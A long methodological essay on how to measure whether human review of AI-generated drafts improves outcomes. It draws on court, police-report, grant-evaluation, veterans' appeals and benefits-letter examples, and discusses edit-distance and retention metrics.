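Students alone were right 88.3% of the time, the tool alone 92.6%, and students with the tool 93.6%. The assistance effect is therefore about 5.3 percentage points, which matches the gain Worledge and colleagues report and is very unlikely to be due to chance. An earlier version, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, reported a gain of 4.9 points from 217 reviews per condition. Students with the tool also saved 12.8 seconds per requirement, or 25.9%, which implies about 37 seconds instead of 49. The trial did not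 time the tool alone.

The review effect is about one percentage point. Of the 76 errors that students avoided with the tool, 61 would also have been avoided if the court had used the tool's answers without review, and the students' review removed the other 15. Worledge and colleagues note that the study did not show a statistically significant advantage for students with the tool over the tool alone. The answer key could also be wrong in places, since the research assistants agreed with one another only 88% of the time on the date of last payment.

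The effect of review can be small even when reviewers change many recommendations. Worledge and colleagues report that students with the tool caught most of its 106 mistakes. If "most" means more than half, they corrected at least 54. But they finished with 91 wrong answers, so they must have introduced at least 39 new errors by rejecting recommendations that were right. Better reviewers might make the same corrections and avoid many of the new errors.

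The kind of error matters too. The paper's figures on defective cases imply that 89 of the 1,428 correct answers were "not satisfied". Students without the tool missed 22 of these defects and raised 145 false alarms, while students with it missed 14 and raised 77. So most of the tool's measured benefit came from preventing false alarms, although the audit had found that the court let too many bad cases through. The students were much stricter than the court, which left less room for the tool to reduce missed defects.

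Someone who ticked "satisfied" every time without opening a file would have been wrong 89 times, slightly better than the students with the tool. But all 89 errors would be missed defects, some of which could make a defendant pay money that the court should not have awarded. The accuracy figure treats missed defects and false alarms as equally bad. Ben-Michael and colleagues handled this problem in the bail trial by trying many different weights. The same can be done here for the assistance effect but not for the review effect, because the paper doesn't divide the tool's own errors into missed defects and false alarms.

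The rule about unfinished answers matters for the same reason. "Satisfied" was the right answer about 94% of the time, so students who ran out of time usually got credit for work they hadn't done. If students without the tool ran out of time more often, which seems likely since they were slower, the rule made the tool look less useful than it was. The bias is probably small, because at 49 seconds per requirement an average case took under six minutes.

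This trial avoids most of the difficulties with AI drafts. The students didn't write instructions for the tool, so its answers didn't depend on them. Each requirement had a correct answer, and some students worked without AI. The students and the tool assessed the same files, so the researchers could measure the effect of review without letting the tool decide any real cases.

The results may not carry over to the court. Its staff have more experience than the students, but they have four minutes per case instead of ten and no standard checklist. With less time, they might accept more of the tool's answers without reading them, which would reduce the effect of review towards zero. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court.

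### What a written rationale adds

The Default Assistant gave students a recommendation, an explanation and links to the evidence together, so the trial can't show which of these helped. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, separated the recommendation from the explanation. They worked with MIT Solve, which runs yearly competitions for ventures with a social purpose. Their 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, decided which of 48 entries to a health equity competition should go on to the next stage.

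The evaluators worked with no AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the same recommendation and a written rationale. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of these three conditions and picked the entries at random. Any difference beyond chance between the two AI conditions therefore comes from the rationale.

Evaluators who saw either kind of recommendation were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those who saw none. When GPT-4 failed an entry on an objective criterion, which evaluators could check against facts, adding a rationale made no significant difference. But on subjective criteria, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Lane and colleagues found the same pattern among experts and non-experts. One plausible explanation is that evaluators have few facts against which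 to check a fluent paragraph on whether an idea is original.

A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reported that across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were "19% more likely" to agree with the AI's recommendation. The 19% is probably a difference in percentage points. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the technology consultancy Okoone, evaluators without AI agreed with the recommendation, which was hidden from them, 54% of the time, while those in each AI condition agreed about 75% of the time. A relative increase of 19% would have raised agreement from 54% to only 64%.

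If agreement was about 75% with or without a rationale, the rationale had little effect on average. Its effect was concentrated in rejections, where it seems to have done harm. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version of the study, in which the rationale led evaluators to reject more entries that an independent expert panel thought should advance and made them less likely to overrule GPT-4 when it was wrong. An agency that looked only at average agreement would have missed the harm.

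The two versions of the study report different effects on decision quality. In the 2025 abstract, evaluators in both AI conditions did better than those without AI. In the version that Wright quotes, only the bare recommendation improved decisions. In both versions, adding a rationale did not improve on the bare recommendation. "Quality" here means agreement with the expert panel, since rejected ventures pose the same selective labels problem as detained defendants.

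Researchers could also estimate a review effect from this experiment by scoring GPT-4's own recommendations against the panel's verdicts. The estimate would be rough because, with only 48 entries, one different recommendation would change the model's score by about two percentage points.

Other studies also give little reason to expect that added prose improves decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a large experiment on classification tasks, varied how persuasive the explanations were. More persuasive explanations made no meaningful difference to accuracy compared with showing the prediction alone. Exploratory results suggested that they may have made it harder for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones. DHInsights (2026) reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which family doctors and lay people judged pictures of skin lesions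 with various kinds of AI help, and describes the explanations as harmful in some situations.

None of this settles whether the Default Assistant's explanations were useful. Worledge and colleagues built the explanations around quotations that a reviewer can check, because earlier research had found that such explanations reduce over-reliance on wrong advice. To test whether they do so in court, the researchers would need a third group of reviewers who see only "satisfied" or "not satisfied".

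### What a pass or a tick leaves out

Errors can be counted in both experiments because most of the text is not assessed. The final product is a set of ticks in the Los Angeles trial and a pass or a fail at MIT Solve. A benefits letter also contains a decision, so an agency could run the same kind of trial and record only whether each letter awards the right amount, but it would learn nothing about the rest of the letter.

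Most obviously, these designs don't show whether a reviewer got the reasons right. In the Los Angeles trial, a case failed a requirement if it failed any of the smaller questions within it, so a student who objected to the wrong detail could still get the mark for the requirement. A wrong reason in a refusal letter can harm the claimant, because she will prepare her appeal against it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) varies the decision and the reasons separately. Participants compare three AI advisors on everyday dilemmas. One advisor matches both the decision that the participant's values favour and the reasons for it, one matches only the decision, and one matches only the reasons. Participants then say whether they would consult each advisor, let it draft a message for them to review, or let it act for them. The design measures which advisors people choose, so it can't show whether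 they would correct a bad reason in a draft.

Omissions are harder to detect, since there is nothing on the page to mark as wrong. In a hypothetical example from *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in its drafts. The memos could still be badly wrong, because the software might fail to retrieve the decisive precedent, and the 99% figure does not measure how often lawyers notice a missing case.

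A fixed list of findings also leaves out any fact that nobody thought to include. The Default Assistant covered seven requirements, while the court's attorneys check more than a dozen. Several judges in Los Angeles are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, but a reviewer in the trial who raised a hearsay problem outside the seven requirements would have earned nothing for it. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that building a checklist into software can make a court's practices harder to change.

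A count of correct decisions also leaves out tone. Two letters can refuse the same claim for the same reason and give the same deadline, yet one may leave the claimant thinking that an appeal is pointless. If an official rewrites that letter, the claimant may act differently, but the count will show no effect from the review.

Researchers can recover some of this by scoring the text separately. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 450 people in Germany reported illegal posts on a mock social network, with one of two kinds of AI help or none. Participants chose a legal category, which was right or wrong, and explained their choice in writing. Human coders rated the explanations, and participants could earn a bonus for covering the key legal points and weighing whether action was proportionate. An agency could have its letters rated the same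 way, but raters would also have to read the claimant's file to see what a letter leaves out.

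## How can we learn what would have happened without the review?

An office that drafts letters with AI may keep only F, the version it sends, which isn't enough to calculate the review effect or the assistance effect. The software may delete the AI draft, A, and the letter the official would have written alone, H, doesn't exist unless somebody arranges for him to write it. Even if the office has saved A, nobody knows how the claimant would have responded to it.

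An agency can preserve A by saving a file. To get H, it needs some cases, or at least some part of each case, in which the official can't see a draft. To learn what unreviewed drafts would have led to, it has to vary how much review each draft gets.

### Keeping the AI draft

Axon, which makes police equipment, sells Draft One, a tool that turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a police report. The text contains bracketed gaps where the officer can add what he saw, though he can also delete them. He corrects the rest, signs a statement that he has reviewed the report, and pastes the text into his department's records system.

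The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated the tool in 2025 using police records and Axon's own manuals. It found that the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. The logs recorded that the officer had requested a draft, signed the statement or changed a setting, but not what he had edited. EFF campaigns against AI-written police reports, but an Axon product manager also said the company did not store the original draft "by design", because it didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers.

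Some departments couldn't identify which reports had started as AI drafts. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it requires a disclosure in each report and could search for that wording. Such a list gives researchers F for every AI-assisted report, but not A.

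Suppose one of those reports says that a man made a threatening gesture. The officer may have seen the gesture, or the model may have inferred it from the audio, since Draft One doesn't process the video. To measure the effect of review, researchers need to know whether the officer added a true detail or left a false one in place. The video can't show that, though it might show whether the gesture happened.

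Researchers can still measure speed without the drafts, because they need only a record of officers' time. A trial of the tool in Manchester, New Hampshire, measured how long officers took to write reports. EFF describes the evidence on time savings as mixed. Even a large saving would not show whether the officers corrected mistakes or stopped looking for them.

If a department still has the audio, and the vendor has kept the old model and its instructions, researchers could run the model on the audio again. The model picks its words partly by chance, so a new draft won't match the one the officer saw, and researchers can't use it to tell what the officer changed. But over a thousand reports, the new drafts should contain about as many errors as the lost ones, so researchers could use them to estimate the average number of errors before review.

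California has since passed a law, SB 524, that requires police departments to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report, and to disclose on the report that they used AI. When the governor signed it, EFF said that departments using Draft One would have to save the drafts themselves or stop using the product unless Axon changed it.

The first draft may not be the one the officer reviewed. If he discards two drafts and edits the third, comparing the first draft with the final report will attribute some of the model's changes to him. Researchers therefore need an archive of every version. Raters could then check the draft he edited and the final report against the video, count the errors in each, and estimate how review affected accuracy. They still wouldn't know whether a prosecutor would have brought a different charge after reading the unedited draft.

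### What Colorado presumes when nobody knows

The Colorado General Assembly faced a similar gap in the evidence and responded by shifting the burden of proof. Its *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) puts duties on businesses that use AI to "materially influence" decisions in areas such as employment, lending and housing. An output counts only if it affects the outcome, which depends on what the business would have decided without the output. This can't be observed directly, because an employer who has seen a candidate's score can't go back and decide without having seen it.

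The state's attorney general adopted rules on hiring decisions in November 2026. Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the rules presume an output influenced a decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the employer reviews it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so. A decision that went against the output also counts as evidence.

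These records can show that someone had a real opportunity to disagree, but they are weaker evidence about the output's effect. Under the same presumption, we would conclude that the recommendation influenced every decision for which the Wisconsin judge received a printout, although the judge agreed with it nearly as often without seeing it. A decision against the output shows that the output didn't settle that case, but the employer might have reached the same decision without any AI.

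The Act may have little effect on drafting tools, because it excludes those that a person uses solely to draft or summarise information for human review. The exclusion would probably cover software that puts a manager's decision into polite English, but might not cover a tool that writes an assessment ending in a recommendation. Businesses must keep records for at least three years to demonstrate compliance. The Act's examples are version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of changes made to reduce risk, but not the drafts themselves.

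The invented benefits office would be outside the Act anyway. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the state's law department has said that the Act doesn't apply to state and local governments, though it encourages them to comply voluntarily. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As of late November, the rules still needed a legal opinion and publication before becoming final, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). A court order also bars the attorney general from enforcing the Act until 14 days after a ruling on a motion by the AI company xAI, if xAI files one.

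### Finding out what the official would have written

An agency can get both A and H for the same claim through silent generation, which means running the model without showing the official its draft. The official writes his own letter, and the system stores the model's version for researchers. Court staff in Dane County did the equivalent when they computed a recommendation for every case and withheld half of the printouts.

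Silent generation alone can't measure either effect, because the official never reviews the hidden draft and there is no F. The agency needs to show the draft in a random half of the claims and hide it in the other half. Suppose it does this with 1,000 claims, and raters who know the correct decisions find these invented results:

- Among the 500 claims with a hidden draft, 60 of the officials' letters and 50 of the stored drafts are wrong.
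- Among the 500 claims with a visible draft, 45 of the reviewed letters are wrong.

The error rates are 12% for H, 10% for A and 9% for F. The assistance effect is therefore 3 fewer errors per 100 letters, and the review effect is 1 fewer. The raters can estimate the review effect more precisely by also marking the original drafts in the visible half, which gives them A and F for the same claims. None of these measurements requires sending a claimant an unreviewed letter.

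The stored draft must come from standard instructions, since an official who doesn't know about it can't write instructions for it. If officials normally write their own instructions, the comparison with F reflects the effect of those instructions as well as their editing. H can also change over time. An official who has read AI drafts for a year may have picked up their phrasing or lost some practice at writing, so his unaided letters may differ from those he wrote before he had the tool.

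A hidden draft may contain a warning that nobody has read. For example, it may tell a patient that her symptoms need urgent attention when the doctor's reply doesn't. The clinic could have software scan the stored drafts for emergencies and alert the doctor, then count those cases as ones where the AI intervened. Researchers should still keep these cases in their randomly assigned groups, because removing the most serious cases from one group would bias the comparison.

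In a second method, the official reads the file and records a decision that he can't change later. He then opens the draft and produces the final letter. Researchers can compare the same person's decisions on the same claim before and after he sees the draft. The pension experiment in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* used a similar sequence.

To supply H, the official would have to write the whole letter twice, which would defeat the purpose of the tool. In practice, he might record only "refuse" and a one-line reason. Researchers would then know his initial decision but not the tone or details of the letter he would have written.

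The lock can also change what it measures. An official who has recorded a view may defend it, so the draft has less influence than it would in normal work. Or he may put little effort into the first answer because he knows a draft is coming, which makes the draft look more useful than it is. To discourage low effort, the agency could tell officials that in a random fifth of claims they will never see a draft and their first judgement will stand. It could also require the lock for only half the claims and compare the final letters. If the two sets differ, the lock has changed the outcome.

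Some employers might adopt locked judgements for legal reasons. National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026) describes a standard that Colorado's attorney general considered before adopting the rules. An employer could rebut the presumption that AI influenced a decision by showing that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the AI's output. If employers kept such records for every candidate, researchers could count how often people changed their minds after seeing the output.

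Colorado's adopted rules may create another, smaller source of human judgements. Staney reports that a rejected candidate can ask for a human review, in which AI "may not assist". The review produces a second decision, made without AI, where AI played a part in the first. But only rejected candidates who ask get a review, and they may have had unusually strong cases. The reviewer may also know the first result, so the second decision isn't a clean substitute for H.

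The third method doesn't disrupt anyone's work. Researchers take cases that people settled before they had AI, run a current model on the same files, and compare its drafts with what the people wrote (H). These human-written versions already exist, often in large numbers.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 2026 university article, describes an analysis of 146,000 written conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians at a large rural health system. The researchers built a tool that compares AI replies with real ones, and used it to evaluate six models, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The AI replies often differed from what clinicians would write. They were too long, failed to ask follow-up questions or included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

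In one example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet. A physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. The AI's answer might have seemed fine to someone who wasn't thinking about other causes.

The researchers also adapted the models to how individual physicians write, which improved accuracy by 33% and reduced editing by 26%. The editing figure is best read as an estimate of how much a draft would need to change to match a doctor's reply. Dartmouth says the team has not yet studied how long doctors actually spend editing. A doctor may leave a draft unchanged even though he would have written something else, so the distance between A and H doesn't measure the edits that turn A into F.

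An AI reply can differ from the doctor's without being worse. The researchers found that the AI replies tended to be more empathetic and thorough than those of physicians who were short of time. If raters treat the doctor's reply as the correct answer, they will mark the AI wrong for including a kind sentence that the doctor had no time to write. Raters should instead judge both replies against the patient's record, without knowing which is which.

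The method works only if people wrote the old replies without AI. Dartmouth describes a portal that uses AI to draft replies, and in the nausea example the physician replaced the AI's suggestion. Any reply that began as an AI draft is F, and comparing it with a new draft would make the model look closer to unaided doctors than it is. Researchers should use cases from before the drafting tool was switched on, or exclude every reply for which the system offered a draft.

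Conversations pose a further problem because each message depends on the one before. If the woman had answered the doctor's question about pregnancy, her next message would contain information that the AI's reply would not have prompted. A model that drafts the second reply from this conversation therefore benefits from the doctor's question. Researchers can fairly compare the first replies, but the rest of the conversation doesn't show what would have happened if the AI's first reply had been sent.

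| Method | What researchers get | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Silent generation | A and H for the same claim | F for that claim, and how the claimant would have responded to A |
| Locked first judgement | The official's own decision, then F | The letter he would have written alone, and whether the lock changed F |
| Current model on old cases | H from the archive and a new A | F, and whether today's officials would write the same H |

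### A second check for a random sample of drafts

Researchers can vary the review and leave the drafting as it is, to see how people respond to drafts with and without review. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides veterans' appeals over their benefits, did this for administrative reasons. For nearly 15 years, it randomly selected between 5% and 10% of its judges' draft opinions for an extra check by a team of full-time staff attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the opinion before the Board issued it.

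People wrote these opinions, and the programme did not involve generative AI. Its goals were to measure the accuracy of the opinions and to reduce how often they were reversed on appeal. The drafts that got the extra check were chosen at random, so the remaining cases show what would have happened without it.

Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, used the Board's internal data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. They found that the check had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often those appeals led to a reversal. The estimates were precise, so a shortage of cases doesn't explain the result.

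An invented calculation shows why the size of the study matters. Suppose the attorneys write a memo on 5% of the drafts they check, and each memo lowers the chance of a reversal by 20 percentage points. The effect across all checked cases is:

5% × 20 points = 1 point

If 10% of cases would end in a reversal without review, an office would need roughly 14,000 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point. A trial with 500 in each group would very probably miss it. The Board's programme checked tens of thousands of cases and left several hundred thousand unchecked, enough to detect an effect well below one percentage point under the same assumptions.

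Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the programme probably failed because of its design. The Board used the same process to correct errors and to produce a performance figure for accuracy, and these aims conflicted. Every error the attorneys flagged would help a judge fix an opinion but lower the accuracy figure. An organisation that wants a high figure has a reason to define errors narrowly, which means judges hear about fewer of their mistakes.

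Agencies that use AI drafts could create the same conflict. Suppose the benefits office publishes an accuracy rate for the tool based on the share of drafts that officials approve unchanged. A manager who championed the tool would then have a reason to discourage edits. The office could avoid this by having separate raters measure accuracy on a random sample and leaving reviewers' corrections out of the published figure.

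The Board's design suits AI drafts because researchers don't need a score or ranking and don't have to define every possible error in advance. They also don't need H, so the design works in an office where everyone uses AI. The agency only has to select drafts at random, record which ones it selected and follow what happens to the claimants.

But the Board's result says little about the value of the first human reading. A judge had already worked on every opinion before the attorneys saw it. If G is the version after a second check, the Board's experiment estimated:

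average of Y(G) − Y(F)

The review effect compares F with A instead. An AI draft may reach the official before anyone has read it, so the official may catch obvious mistakes that a judge would already have removed. A second reader could therefore add nothing even if the first prevents many errors. Judges' legal errors may also be easier or harder to spot than a model's mistakes, so the result doesn't transfer directly even to a second check of AI drafts.

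The comparison also misses any benefit the programme had for the unchecked cases. Judges who knew that the attorneys might read any opinion could have taken more care with all of them. A judge who received a memo could also have avoided the same mistake in later cases. Either effect would improve the comparison group and make the extra check look less useful than it was. To measure these wider benefits, an agency could check, for example, 5% of drafts in some offices and 20% in others, and compare the offices' overall results.

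Appeals also miss some errors. A veteran who loses a valid claim may not appeal, and one who receives too much has no reason to. The benefits office would miss the same kinds of errors if it counted only successful appeals. It could have raters examine a random sample of letters from each group, including letters nobody contested.

### Review that starts at a cutoff

Some agencies would rather concentrate reviewers on risky cases than choose cases at random. If they select those cases with a clear rule, the rule creates the kind of cutoff that the Kentucky study used. For example, an agency might require a second official to check any letter about a claim worth $5,000 or more. Researchers could then look for a sudden change in outcomes at $5,000.

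A cutoff based on the value of the claim is harder to manipulate than one based on the model's confidence, because running the model again doesn't change the claimant's past wages. Staff might still split a claim or adjust an estimate to keep it below the cutoff. Researchers can look for this by counting the claims just above and just below the cutoff. If the cutoff is $5,000, an unusual cluster at $4,990 would suggest that somebody is avoiding the second check, and the claims just below the cutoff would no longer be a fair comparison for those just above it.

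Offices rarely follow a rule perfectly. Officials may ask for a second check on a confusing claim below the line, and some claims above it may go unchecked in a busy week. Suppose the figures near the line are as follows.

| Invented figures near the $5,000 line | Just below | Just above | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters that get a second check | 10% | 90% | 80 points |
| Letters overturned on appeal | 8.0% | 7.2% | 0.8 points fewer |

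Crossing the line lowers the share of letters overturned by 0.8 points, but it changes whether a second official checks the letter in only 80% of cases. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of the check on letters for which the line made the difference:

−0.8 ÷ 0.8 = −1 point

Comparing all checked letters with all unchecked ones would bring back selection bias, because officials ask for extra checks on confusing claims.

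The calculation assumes that nothing else relevant changes at $5,000. If claimants above that amount also get free legal advice, more of them may appeal successfully, which would hide a benefit of the check. An agency can help by choosing a cutoff that no other rule uses. If it later moves the cutoff to $3,000, researchers can see whether the jump in outcomes moves to $3,000 too.

Review could make little difference for claims near the $5,000 line but a large difference for $50,000 claims or complicated small ones. The agency could learn about the small ones by reviewing a random 5% of the letters below the line. To learn about the large ones in the same way, it would have to exempt some high-value letters from review.

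### Is it ethical to send drafts without review?

The simplest way to measure the effect of review would be to send a random selection of AI drafts straight to claimants. In medicine, this is hard to imagine at present, because a reply that misses a dangerous symptom could cause irreversible harm. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the Dartmouth study, said he didn't foresee a time when the portal could reply to a patient without a clinician editing the message first.

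Benefits letters vary more in what is at stake. A wrong refusal could make someone lose her home, while a clumsy sentence in a letter confirming a change of address will probably do no harm. Review also makes claimants wait longer for their letters. If nobody knows whether faster letters are worth a few more mistakes, withholding review from some low-risk letters could be defensible. The agency should first have raters compare stored drafts with reviewed letters, because there is no excuse for exposing claimants to errors that this comparison could have found.

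An agency that already sends some automated letters without review can take an easier approach and add review to a random sample of them, as the Board of Veterans' Appeals did with its second check. Nobody gets less protection than before, and the remaining letters show what happens without review. The agency can then measure the effect of the first human reading, which the Board's experiment couldn't do.

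Where officials review every letter, the office could randomise some of their edits after they finish. Officials would mark each edit as essential or optional. Corrections to facts, decisions and deadlines would always go out. If a letter had only optional edits, such as a change in tone, the office would randomly send the claimant either the AI draft (A) or the final edited letter (F). The office could then see whether these edits affect how many people reply, appeal or call for help, without knowingly sending anyone a false statement.

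This design also needs far fewer letters than sending drafts out unread. If officials edit 6% of letters, as in the invented approval log, the whole review effect apart from delay comes from that 6%. An effect of 1 point across all letters would then be nearly 17 points among the edited ones. If all the edits were optional, about 140 edited letters in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. The office would get that many edited letters from fewer than 5,000 drafts, but would need about 28,000 drafts if it randomised review across all letters.

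Leaving out letters that need essential edits would make the experiment smaller, and it couldn't show what those edits achieve. Raters can count the wrong decisions that essential edits correct, but the consequences for claimants remain uncertain. An official might also label an edit optional to avoid an argument, so someone other than the researchers would need to check the labels before any unedited letter goes out.

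## How can deference be measured when reviewers edit a draft?

A judge who sees a risk score either follows its recommendation or overrides it, so researchers can easily count how often each happens. By contrast, an official who edits an AI-drafted letter may keep the decision but change the amount and rewrite the explanation. Counting every edit as an override would include added commas, but counting only changed decisions would miss substantive edits such as a corrected appeal deadline.

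The usual definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance do not fit edited drafts well. As *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes them, people over-rely on AI when they accept a wrong output and under-rely when they reject a right one. But a letter with nine true sentences and one false one is only partly right, and an official who edits it neither accepts nor rejects it.

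An agency that measures deference wants to know how far the AI draft, rather than the official's own judgement, determines the final letter. Most measures instead record retention, or how much of the draft remains in the letter.

### How much of the text survives?

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft (A) into the final version (F). Dividing by the length of the longer text puts short and long letters on the same scale:

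normalised edit distance = edits needed ÷ length of the longer text

The result is 0 if the official changes nothing and 1 if nothing survives. Researchers can count either characters or words.

Another approach breaks the text into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

n-gram retention = n-grams of A that also appear in F ÷ all n-grams in A

Suppose an AI draft contains the sentence "You are entitled to benefits for the week of March 2." One official inserts "not" before "entitled". Another rewrites the sentence as "Your claim for the seven days from March 2 has succeeded."

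| Edit | Normalised edit distance (words) | 3-grams retained | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert "not" | 1 ÷ 12 = 8% | 7 of 9 | Reversed |
| Reword the whole sentence | 10 ÷ 11 = 91% | 0 of 9 | Unchanged |

Both measures rank these edits in the reverse order of their importance to the claimant. The problem is worse in a full letter, because inserting one word into a 300-word draft changes only 0.3% of it.

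Embedding-based measures try to compare meaning. A model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. If a and f are the embeddings of the draft and the final version, then:

cosine similarity = (a · f) ÷ (|a| × |f|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The reworded sentence would probably score high, as it should. But the sentence with "not" in it could also score high, because it has the same topic and almost the same words as the draft.

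### How far does a person move towards the advice?

If the recommendation is a number, researchers can use a measure that comes closer to deference:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

Suppose an official first puts a claimant's weekly benefit at $200, then reads an AI draft that recommends $300 and settles on $275. He has moved $75 of the $100 between his first figure and the draft's, so the weight of advice is 75 ÷ 100 = 0.75. It would be 0 if he had ignored the draft's figure and 1 if he had adopted it.

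The formula needs the initial $200. Without it, a final figure of $300 could mean that the official moved towards the draft or that he had reached $300 on his own. The pension experiment described earlier collects this starting figure, and an office could collect it by having the official lock in a first judgement before seeing the draft.

Weight of advice can't be calculated when the official and the model start with the same figure, because the formula divides by zero, so researchers have to leave those cases out. If the two start a dollar apart, a small change of mind can produce an extreme score. The measure also counts all movement as an effect of the advice, although people sometimes change an answer just because they look at it again. A comparison group that reconsiders without seeing a draft would show how often that happens.

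The formula can't be applied to most of a letter, because most of what a letter says isn't on a numerical scale. For example, an official can't move 75% of the way from "you resigned" to "your employer dismissed you".

### Classifying edits by what they change

Researchers have to read and classify the edits to know whether editing mattered. For a benefits letter, they could record whether each edit changed the decision, the amount, a date, the stated reason or only the wording.

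The right categories for edits depend on the outcome, Y, because an edit contributes to the review effect only if it changes Y. For example, adding a paragraph of explanation contributes nothing if Y is whether the letter awards the right amount, but it might contribute a lot if Y is whether the claimant appeals in time.

*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) classifies the edits thirty beginners made to AI drafts of audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening in a video, for short videos. It separates minor rewrites, which changed the wording but not the information, from major ones, which changed the information substantially. One draft for an origami video told viewers to turn the paper 45 degrees when the video showed a 90-degree turn. Correcting this error would change only one number, so it would add very little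 to the edit distance.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled the edits that required judgement, and two researchers checked every label. They saw the model's answer before giving their own, so they were themselves reviewing AI output and may have let some wrong labels through. They could have tested for this by labelling a random sample before seeing the model's answers.

Coding errors can badly distort the results when important edits are rare. Suppose an office edits 1,000 letters, and 50 of the edits change what the claimant is owed. A coder, whether a person or a language model, catches 90% of those 50 but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 950. The coder reports about 45 + 48 = 93 important edits, nearly twice the true number. In general:

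measured share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Here p is the true share of important edits, s is the share of those that the coder catches, and f is the share of unimportant edits that the coder wrongly flags. Rearranging gives a correction:

p = (measured share − f) ÷ (s − f)

To estimate s and f, the office needs experts to code a random sample of the edits without seeing the coder's labels. An overall accuracy figure can't be used in the formula because it combines both kinds of error. One example is the 81% agreement with human judgements that Padmakumar and colleagues report for GPT-5.2 when it labelled how programmers had used AI output.

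When researchers compare two groups of letters, coding errors can hide a difference or create one. If s and f are the same in both groups, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by s − f, which makes it 15% too small with the figures above. But important edits may be harder to spot in heavily rewritten letters. Suppose the coder catches 60% of them there and 90% in lightly edited letters. If 5% of the letters in each group contain an important edit, the coder will find one in 3% of the heavily rewritten letters and 4.5% of the lightly edited ones, even without any false alarms.

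A language model that codes edits may overlook the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the drafts. It would then tend to miss the corrections the drafts most needed, and review would look less useful than it was. Human coders may favour whichever version they know a person wrote, so they should see the two versions in random order and without labels.

### Similarity that the draft did not cause

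A draft and the submitted version can match for reasons other than deference. In *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing*, a paper from the company ML Research Labs, Yu, Mathew and Wang (2026) evaluated a system that drafts bids for public contracts. For one bid, a person completed and submitted a form, working from the system's draft. Of the 10-grams in the submitted form, 26% were already in the blank form, because both contain the buyer's questions and instructions. A simple comparison of the draft with the submission would count this boilerplate as text that the person had kept.

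After removing the boilerplate, Yu and colleagues found that 20.5% of the text in the person's answers also appeared in the draft, while only 7.9% of the draft's answer text survived. The figures describe the same two documents but differ because the first divides the shared text by the length of the final answers and the second by the length of the draft, which was apparently more than twice as long. If retention means how much of the draft survived, it is 7.9%, and quoting 20.5% instead will make the draft seem far more influential.

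Retention was only 1.2% for the typical answer. Every pricing answer scored zero because the system was designed to leave a placeholder there for a person to fill in, so those zeros are not evidence that the person disagreed with the system.

A match can also come from the reviewer's own words. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, ran two experiments in which people wrote short stories or product pitches, some with a chat assistant. A participant might type a good phrase into a request, get it back in the AI's reply and keep it. Jo and Raghavan therefore attributed an n-gram to the AI only if it appeared in a reply and not in the request that produced that reply:

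adoption = n-grams of F attributable to the AI ÷ all n-grams in F

They used 10-grams for the stories and 3-grams for the much shorter pitches. Other values of n and an embedding-based version ranked participants similarly, with correlations of at least 0.94 for the stories and 0.89 for the pitches.

Counting shared words can miss much of the AI's influence. In one study, the first full stories that the AI wrote for different participants had very similar wording. By the time participants submitted their stories, word-based measures showed almost no difference in similarity between those written with AI and those written without it. On most embedding-based measures, the AI-assisted stories were still more alike. Participants had replaced the AI's phrases but apparently kept some of its plots or style.

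Researchers need texts by people who never saw a draft to find out how much similarity the draft causes. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, asked 47 people to do two writing tasks about a short story, one with an AI suggestion and one without. They compared every answer with the AI suggestion for that task, even if the writer hadn't seen it. The average cosine similarity was 0.676 when the writer had seen the suggestion and 0.642 when they hadn't.

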